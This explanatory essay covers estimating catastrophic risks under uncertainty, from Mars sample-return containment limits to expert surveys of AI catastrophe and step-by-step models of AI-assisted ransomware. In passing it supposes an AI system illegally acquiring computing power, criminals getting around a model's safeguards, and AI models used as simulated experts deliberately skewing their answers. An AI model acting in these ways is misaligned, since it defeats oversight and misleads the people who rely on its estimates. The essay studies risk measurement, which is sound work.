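According to the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious and plausible danger without waiting for scientific proof. The European Science Foundation considered four versions:

- **Uncertainty is no reason to avoid regulation.** This was too weak, because the public would expect firm controls.
- **Stay well below the level known to be harmful.** Nobody knows that level for Martian material.
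- **Use the best available technology.** The report chose this version.
- **Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.** Nobody can show this, so the mission would have to be cancelled.

Choosing the third version depends partly on wanting the mission to go ahead. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would leave the samples on Mars. The third version requires only the best technology available at a reasonable cost, and a reasonable cost is hard to determine without some idea of the harm. The report added the one-in-a-million limit partly for this reason. If existing technology can't meet the limit, engineers have to develop something better.

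### The meteorite argument

Impacts on Mars throw rocks into space, and some of them land on Earth. Cataldo and colleagues point out that some arrive quickly enough to avoid a sterilising dose of radiation. If Mars has life, it has therefore probably reached Earth already, without causing a catastrophe. On this view, strict containment protects people from something that has been reaching Earth naturally for a very long time. The argument matters in practice because planetary protection makes a mission considerably more expensive and complex.

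Cataldo and colleagues accept most of this argument but reply that the potential for harm is still "not zero", so their mission would contain the samples anyway. A stronger reply is that a spacecraft carries its samples gently in sealed tubes, while a meteorite goes through a violent launch, a journey through space and a fiery landing. Perseverance's samples also include loose soil and rock from an ancient river delta, and organisms in such material might not survive a meteorite's journey.

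The record of past arrivals is also hard to use as evidence of safety. If three million similar deliveries had done no harm, the rule of three would put the chance of harm from the next one below one in a million. But nobody knows how many meteorites carried anything alive, or how closely they resembled the samples. Damage from an arrival millions of years ago might not be recognised, and if the damage had been severe enough, nobody would be here to study the record.

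The meteorite argument is still good evidence that ordinary Martian rock is not very dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about the organisms containment is meant to stop, which could survive the trip to Earth only in a sealed tube.

### The missions and their rules in 2026

The joint American and European mission is over. Its estimated cost had reached $11 billion, and in January 2026 American lawmakers wrote that their spending agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program", according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. They provided $110 million for future Mars missions instead. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports in *Зразки з Марса ніколи не повернуться* that ESA may turn its return spacecraft into a separate mission.

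NASA still wants to bring the samples to Earth, including one that it described as the clearest sign of life yet found on Mars. In January 2027, a new team will start looking for cheaper ways to fetch them, and it should make recommendations by the end of that year, according to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*.

China may therefore be the first to bring samples back from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch around 2028 and return about 500 grams in 2031, according to David (2026), in *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028*. China plans to build a laboratory in the city of Hefei to open the samples and test them for biological hazards. An official at the organisation behind the laboratory said that China would follow COSPAR's policy, but the reported promise doesn't include a numerical limit on releases.

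The rules for Mars have changed little. COSPAR (2026) published a new version of its policy in January, but the main change concerns icy worlds. The European review found that Perseverance's samples probably pose less risk than material from deeper underground, but it did not conclude that agencies could relax the limit. Stoll writes that agencies should immediately reconsider the probability limit if scientists confirm a sign of life on Mars before the samples return. *Sample Return* (2026) describes a NASA and ESA team's work on how to test samples for hazards and when to release them from containment.

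## Expert surveys of AI catastrophe: what can be done with opinions that disagree

Planners of Mars missions could not estimate the harm from a leak, but they could set a limit on its probability and design a spacecraft to meet that limit. Nobody can confidently estimate either the harm from an AI catastrophe or its probability. Expert opinion is the most direct evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is, but experts disagree enormously. Officials therefore need to know whether the disagreement would change a given decision, because if it wouldn't, they can act despite it.

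### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, from discrimination and fraud to new weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

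For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These are the five with the highest average severity:

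| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

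The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far such experts might be from the truth.

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%), and it was at least 5% for every risk. But the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

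The overall probability of a catastrophe depends on how the 18 risks are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they mostly described the same few events, it could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The categories overlap, since an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

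The experts also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general. All its members work on AI risk, some volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 people with tracked invitations completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with strong forecasting records do.

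### One word for very different catastrophes

The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of ten scales. Examples include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries and a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to use the highest level that any one kind reached.

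These thresholds are very unequal. If each life is worth $10 million, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes the deaths of all eight billion people, a loss of $80,000 trillion, or 800,000 times the financial threshold. "Core damage" at a nuclear reactor has the same weakness, because it covers both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

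The financial scale was also hard to apply. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put a loss in between. The researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Even the higher threshold may include losses that are not disasters. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Another asked whether to count all harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI.

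Some of the 21.5% may therefore reflect a few years of expensive cybercrime and some may reflect human extinction, and nobody can separate the two using the published averages. This makes the figure easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions" and gives the full definition only later. An expert could have assigned 21 points to "catastrophic" while expecting only financial losses.

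The definition of catastrophe also affects the study's main policy conclusion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is about 2% a year, or 200 times the 1 in 10,000 that the National Academies thought the public would probably not accept for dams. The conclusion is hard to dispute if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less obvious if it is a loss of $100 billion spread over the world economy.

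### Two groups 250 times apart

Other surveys have covered only human extinction, which removes most of the ambiguity about harm, and the probabilities people give are far apart. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) cites a forecasting study in which a "concerned" group put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001.

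The concerned group thought it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The groups also disagreed about what counts as a good argument, with the concerned group giving more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

In a larger tournament in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimated probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

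Waiting alone will not settle the matter. Suppose the concerned group's 25% is spread evenly over 75 years, which is about 0.4% a year. Both groups then expect no catastrophe next year, so they would learn little from a year without one. By Bayes' theorem, ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds towards the sceptics by only about 4%. Even if humanity reached 2100 safely, the odds would have shifted by only a third, because the concerned group had given that outcome a 75% chance.

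Engineering has had larger disagreements about risk, but accidents could provide evidence to resolve them, whereas nobody could learn from human extinction. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per launch. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers', so a single accident was strong evidence for the engineers' figure.

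*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on an online forum, proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe. One of its examples is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own. Suppose the concerned group gives this a 50% chance within five years and the sceptics give it 5%. If it happens, the odds shift tenfold towards the concerned group, and if it doesn't, they shift almost twofold towards the sceptics.

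The two sides must also agree beforehand on what the event would mean. If an AI model finds many security flaws, one side may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while the other may see a useful warning that will lead governments to regulate in time.

### Should governments use these numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on such estimates, because there are only three ways to justify a probability and none works here. Insurers count past accidents, but there has been no event like extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and some physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to trust the judgement of people whose past forecasts were accurate.

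A good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill at judging rare events, as the essay shows with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Their records would look almost identical. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

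The essay also suggests that the estimates may be too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. It also argues, on political grounds, that a government that wants to ban the free release of AI models has to justify the ban to those who would lose by it, and that an estimate with no method behind it is a poor justification.

Price replies that officials often have only rough and contested probabilities, and that they can't put off choosing until better ones arrive, because doing nothing is also a choice. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. For this reason, emergency rooms treat many patients as possible heart attack cases even though many turn out to be false alarms. He suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit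 on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

One objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then demand any precaution by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny. That is true, but this answer relies on numbers that the critics reject.

Price is right that officials can't avoid judging the probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* does so too when it says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. But Price's rule is better at showing that a danger deserves attention than at showing how much to spend on it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the essay recommends policies that would do some good across a wide range of estimates. To find those policies, officials have to know how much the estimates matter.

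### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are three reasonable answers:

- **Belief, 1/6.** This is the strength of the evidence for a star, and you know of one side that has one.
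- **Plausibility, 4/6.** This is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are blank, but the other four could all have stars.
- **Probability, 1/3.** This is the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, the three answers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

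Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second has almost no evidence either way. An official might respond to the second by paying for research, which would be pointless if the first were right.

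The 250-fold dispute could in principle be of this kind. The sceptics might hold (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), which give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. The two groups would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked them for these figures, though, and Lohn infers from their stated reasons that they probably differed in belief too.

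Lohn's probability formula leaves out ignorance, but another formula could include it. For example, someone might assume that each hidden side of the die is as likely to have a star as not. The chance of a star is then 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or 42%. By the same method, the expert who knows very little would give a probability of about 0.5, so the two experts would no longer agree on 0.25 as they do under Lohn's formula.

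The inputs are also still opinions. You can count the sides of a die, but an expert who reports 0.996 ignorance about AI is guessing how much they don't know. Lohn accepts that such figures may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. His main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that officials keep asking how likely a catastrophe is but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

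### Combining experts

An official who consults several experts may want to combine their opinions into one answer. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen, and shows that the combined answer depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 0.15 to catastrophe and another assigns 0.20, and both mean the remainder as "I don't know." Each is then like a witness who may or may not be reliable, and the case for catastrophe has no support only if both are unreliable. If their reliability is independent, the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's own.

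Now suppose the experts meant that their remaining weights, 0.85 and 0.80, were belief that there would be no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict between their views. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance.

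In a third case, the official trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
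| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% trust in each expert | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% trust in each expert | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| 30% trust in each expert | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Combining the same two answers can give a belief of anywhere from 3% to 32%. This is a good argument for asking experts what they mean and against relying on any one combined figure.

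Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts are independent. Suppose ten experts all rely on the same paper, and each assigns a belief of 0.15 to catastrophe and leaves the other 0.85 uncommitted. Either rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, even though the only evidence is that one paper.

Strong disagreement can produce even stranger results. Suppose one expert gives a 99% chance to a catastrophe before 2050 and 1% to a later one, while another gives 99% to there never being a catastrophe and 1% to a later one. A later catastrophe is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.01% and counts the rest as ignorance, which is more sensible but doesn't help with decisions.

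The 250-fold dispute is a useful test. If neither group admits any ignorance, their probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 combine as follows:

- Simple average: 12.6%
- Logarithmic pooling: 1.8%
- Dempster's rule: 0.03%

Dempster's rule gives a lower probability than either group's own estimate, because it treats every probability below one half as evidence against a catastrophe. Logarithmic pooling suits these groups best, since they have access to much the same evidence. But the highest result from these rules is nearly 400 times the lowest, so the choice of rule affects the estimate even more than the choice of group.

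### When the disagreement changes the decision

Officials can also leave the disagreement unresolved and use the break-even formula from aviation security to ask whether it matters.

Suppose a safety programme costs $50 billion in total between now and 2100 and removes a tenth of the risk over the same period. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself if:

Probability × loss > $50 billion ÷ 0.1 = $500 billion

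The probability must cover the same period as the cost. A five-year probability, such as those in the Delphi study, would not fit a programme that runs to 2100. The two groups' figures do fit, but they are probabilities of extinction, and the example also uses them for smaller catastrophes.

| Loss | Break-even probability | Sceptics (0.1%) | Concerned group (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50% | Not worth it | Not worth it |
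| $10 trillion | 5% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.05% | Worth it | Worth it |

The disagreement affects the decision only if the loss is between $2 trillion and $500 trillion. Both groups should reject the programme if the loss is smaller and support it if the loss is larger. At $10 trillion, for example, the decision depends on which group is right. At $1,000 trillion, even the sceptics should support the programme, since they expect it to prevent $100 billion of losses at a cost of $50 billion.

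The sceptics and the concerned group can agree on a programme but still disagree on how much to spend on it. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1,000 trillion, the sceptics should pay up to $100 billion to remove a tenth of the risk, while the concerned group should pay up to $25 trillion.

Lohn's distinction separates the two experts who both give a probability of 0.25 but differ in how much they know. With a loss of $10 trillion, the expert with no ignorance should support the programme, because 25% is above the break-even probability of 5%. The expert who knows very little has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to support it. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, even a belief of 0.1% is enough to justify the programme. This comparison works for one expert at a time, but Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may not be limits on the probability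 once an analyst has combined experts who disagree.

### When the loss is unknown too

The calculation replaces a dispute about probability with a question about the size of the loss, which nobody can answer for AI either. If each life is valued at $10 million, a loss of $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths, and a loss of $1,000 trillion to 100 million. Both count as catastrophes in the Delphi study, but the dispute about probability affects the decision in only one of them.

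The study's own figures have the same problem. Suppose a $50 billion programme removes a tenth of the risk from dangerous AI capabilities over five years. If the chance of catastrophe is 21.5%, the programme is worth its cost only if the average loss from a catastrophe exceeds $2.3 trillion. A million deaths would be valued well above that figure, but a financial loss of $100 billion would be far below it, so agreeing on the 21.5% is not enough to decide whether to fund the programme.

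If the catastrophe is extinction, the loss is $80,000 trillion counting only people alive today, and the break-even probability for the original programme falls to 1 in 160,000. Both groups' estimates are far above that. Some people would also count everyone who might have lived in the future, which makes the loss almost unlimited. Any measure with the slightest chance of helping then passes the formula's test, however expensive it is, so the formula can't be used to choose between measures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

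A large potential loss is also not evidence that a measure works. Critics of restrictions on AI think some of them would increase the risk. If they are right, the share of the risk removed is negative, and a larger loss makes the measure worse. The case for spending is strongest for measures that are cheap and very likely to reduce the risk. With a loss of $10 trillion, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk for less than $1 billion would be worth its cost even on the sceptics' figure.

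## Modelling AI-assisted attacks: estimating both halves step by step

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% gives other people little to check. Some researchers therefore split the problem into smaller questions, as reactor engineers did with fault trees and event trees. They ask how many criminals would try a certain attack, how often they would succeed, and how much each success would cost. Experts who disagree about the total can then find out which answers they disagree about. Cyberattacks suit this method because ordinary ones happen constantly and leave some record of their cost.

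### A ransomware estimate without AI

The most detailed attempt comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured all harm in dollars and multiplied four factors:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

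Their fullest example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. It covers only groups of about ten criminals who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees in one particular way. Murray and colleagues began with a world in which AI gives the criminals no real help:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

They arrived at 10 groups by starting with about 700 partners of the big ransomware operations and assuming that 200 were groups of the right size. They then multiplied 200 by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), steal data as well as locking it (40%) and break in by the chosen route (29%). They thought the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

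They had three estimates of the yearly attempts per group: 150 from the amount of work ten people can do, 350 from counts of past victims, and 400 from how often a gang needs to be paid to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The 350 estimate assumes that about one attempt in ten succeeds. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same reasoning would give about 550, above the top of their range.

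An attack succeeds only if the criminals complete every step. Nine of the steps can fail, and multiplying their most likely probabilities gives the success rate:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000.

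Murray and colleagues compared their model's result with an outside figure. Their estimates imply that these ten groups, or about 100 people, collect around $20 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are fairly close, but the comparison tests only the product of several factors, so an overestimate of the number of attempts could offset an underestimate of the success rate. It also doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up 80% of the loss.

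### Adding AI to the estimate

Developers already use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure how well AI models can hack. Touzet and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is an input to a risk estimate, not the risk itself. To estimate losses from scores, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to imagine that criminals had an AI model able to solve it and all the easier ones. The experts were asked how many groups would attack, how often, how successful they would be at each step, and how much damage they would do.

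The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they worked only on the model of ransomware against smaller firms. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then make them again. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model for comparison.

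The table uses the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor. The last row multiplies these values in the same way as the estimate without AI, which gives a rough comparison.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
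| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

With the AI of October 2025, the number of groups rises by 20%, attempts by 8%, the chance of success by about 70% and the damage by 12%. Together, these changes multiply the expected loss by about 2.5. The best AI models at that time solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% in BountyBench. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimate for an AI that solves the hardest tasks is probably more relevant now.

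The published totals are much less precise than the table suggests. Murray and colleagues picked one simulated expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and did this 100,000 times. These ranges contain 90% of the results:

- **Best AI of October 2025:** $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most common result of $103 million
- **AI that solves the hardest tasks:** $30 million to $2.9 billion a year, with a most common result of $196 million

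The $103 million and the original $102 million measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. One low draw at any step pulls down the whole product, so the most common result of the simulation is lower than the product of the most likely values. For example, the most common simulated chance of success is 1.6%, while multiplying the most likely values for each step gives 11%.

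The human experts estimated a larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times as large in some cases. The human estimates were not necessarily more accurate. One expert's figure for AI-assisted criminals was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

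The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. It lowered the expected loss in the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is plausible, but part of the decrease came from how they expressed their uncertainty. Suppose an attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million otherwise, so that the average is $10.9 million. An expert who gives a narrow range around $1 million, much as the simulated experts often did, cuts the average by about nine-tenths without having any view about AI.

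Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They published the figures so that other experts could see where they disagree.

### How uncertainty grows along a chain

The ranges are wide mainly because the errors multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps and an expert gives each a 50% chance of success, plus or minus 10 percentage points:

- Every step at 40%: 0.4⁵ = 1.0%
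- Every step at 50%: 0.5⁵ = 3.1%
- Every step at 60%: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

A modest error at each step produces a nearly eightfold range for the whole attack. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so a range of about 2% to 5% is more realistic. But errors about AI are probably related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model's skills tend to improve together, so an expert who underestimates AI at one step will probably underestimate it at the next.

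The ransomware model has nine uncertain steps, and the ranges for three of them span 65 to 70 percentage points. Without AI, the chance of success is 0.11% if every step is at the bottom of its range and 43% if every step is at the top. All nine are very unlikely to be at the same end by coincidence, but a shared misjudgement could shift many of them in the same direction. The simulation partly allows for this by taking all the values in each draw from one expert, which keeps an optimist's estimates together.

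The steps can also be linked in the real world. Suppose half of all firms have weak security, and attackers have an 80% chance at each of five steps. The other half have strong security, and the chance is 20%. The average chance at each step is 50%, so someone who treats the steps as independent gets 3.1% for the whole attack. The correct answer is:

(0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ 2 = 16.4%

The true rate is more than five times higher because nearly all the successes happen at the weak firms.

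Murray and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous step succeeded. In the example, attackers who get past the first step are mostly inside weak firms, so their chance of passing the second is 68% rather than 50%. This works if the experts imagine only the firms where the attack has got that far.

Modelling every link between factors explicitly would take a lot more information, because each pair would need its own estimate. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

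### Bayesian networks and limits on risk

Earlier in 2026, Jackson and co-authors proposed a different method for deciding whether the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks has crossed a limit. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they follow one attack step by step and produce an expected loss. Jackson's network leaves out these steps and includes wider conditions, such as the strength of defences. It produces the probability that the risk has crossed the limit, which officials could tie to a response such as an audit or a pause in releasing the AI model.

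Here is a small example with invented numbers. Officials set a limit of 1% on the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. They think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is skilled enough to help with such an attack, and a 20% chance that criminals can get around its safeguards. If both are true, the yearly chance of the attack is 10%. Otherwise it is 0.5%:

(0.3 × 0.2 × 10%) + (0.94 × 0.5%) = 1.07%

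The model is just over the limit. If a test then confirms that it has the skill, the 30% becomes 100% and the yearly chance rises to 2.4%. Anyone can follow how new evidence about one variable changes the answer, which is an advantage of the method. But the original result depended heavily on a guess about the chance of an attack without the AI model's help. If that chance were 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 0.98%, and the model would pass.

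Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A standard network can't contain loops, although attackers and defenders keep reacting to one another. The tables also grow quickly. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024, few of which would come from data.

The network suits a yes-or-no decision about a limit, and it includes defences, which SaferAI's models don't yet cover in detail. SaferAI's approach is better for finding the step where more protection would help most. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models for different questions.

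### Bands instead of single figures

A third group doubts that precise probabilities make sense here. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

They argue that engineers' usual method of combining the failure rates of a system's parts doesn't suit a modern AI model, because nobody can divide the model into such parts and new training can change how it behaves. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, assessing such a model is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

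Their assessors work through the model's abilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which areas of society it could affect, rather than through parts. They trace paths forward from each ability to possible harms and backward from each harm to the abilities it would require. This should help them find dangers nobody has been discussing, which a team starting from a few familiar scenarios could miss. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

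Bands better reflect how little people know, but they can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and removes the whole risk could prevent expected losses of anywhere from a tenth of its cost to ten times its cost.

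### Can anyone check the models?

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy. People who built all three methods helped write it, so they know the methods' weaknesses well.

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models exist to prevent them. Workshop participants discussed ways to check parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novices an unrestricted AI model, measure how much better they do at a hacking challenge, and compare the result with the experts' estimate.

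Analysts can also vary each input and see how much the answer changes. If even a large change in one factor makes little difference, its accuracy matters less. In SaferAI's formula, though, doubling any of the four factors doubles the expected loss, so the accuracy of all four matters.

Any set of scenarios also leaves some out, so the participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but it can't show that a model is safe to release. This matters because *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the ransomware study, proposes using the estimates as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Adding detail to each scenario doesn't account for the missing ones, and many participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile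 when the data are so poor.

The participants also disagreed about whom to ask for estimates. Few people understand both AI and the relevant field, such as hacking or biology. Skilled general forecasters might do as well on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI model helps at one step of an attack. Simulated experts are cheap and don't tire, but they are AI models themselves, so they may share the blind spots of the models they are judging, and a future model might even deliberately skew its answers.

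The models may still be useful for comparing precautions. In the ransomware model, cutting one step's success rate from 50% to 40% reduces the expected loss by a fifth, whether a successful attack causes $100 million or $1 billion in losses. If several models built on different assumptions rank the same precautions in the same order, officials can have some confidence in the ranking even if the totals differ. The ranking could be wrong, however, if attackers adapt to the precautions, as hijackers might adapt to airport security.

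### Where the data run out

The best data are on ordinary ransomware, and even those are poor. Published averages for ransom payments in 2024 and 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million. In one large survey, the average recovery cost for firms of roughly the modelled size fell from $1.5 million to $638,000 in a year. Counts of attempts are even less reliable. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each person in the ransomware business, presumably because it counted every scan or fraudulent email.

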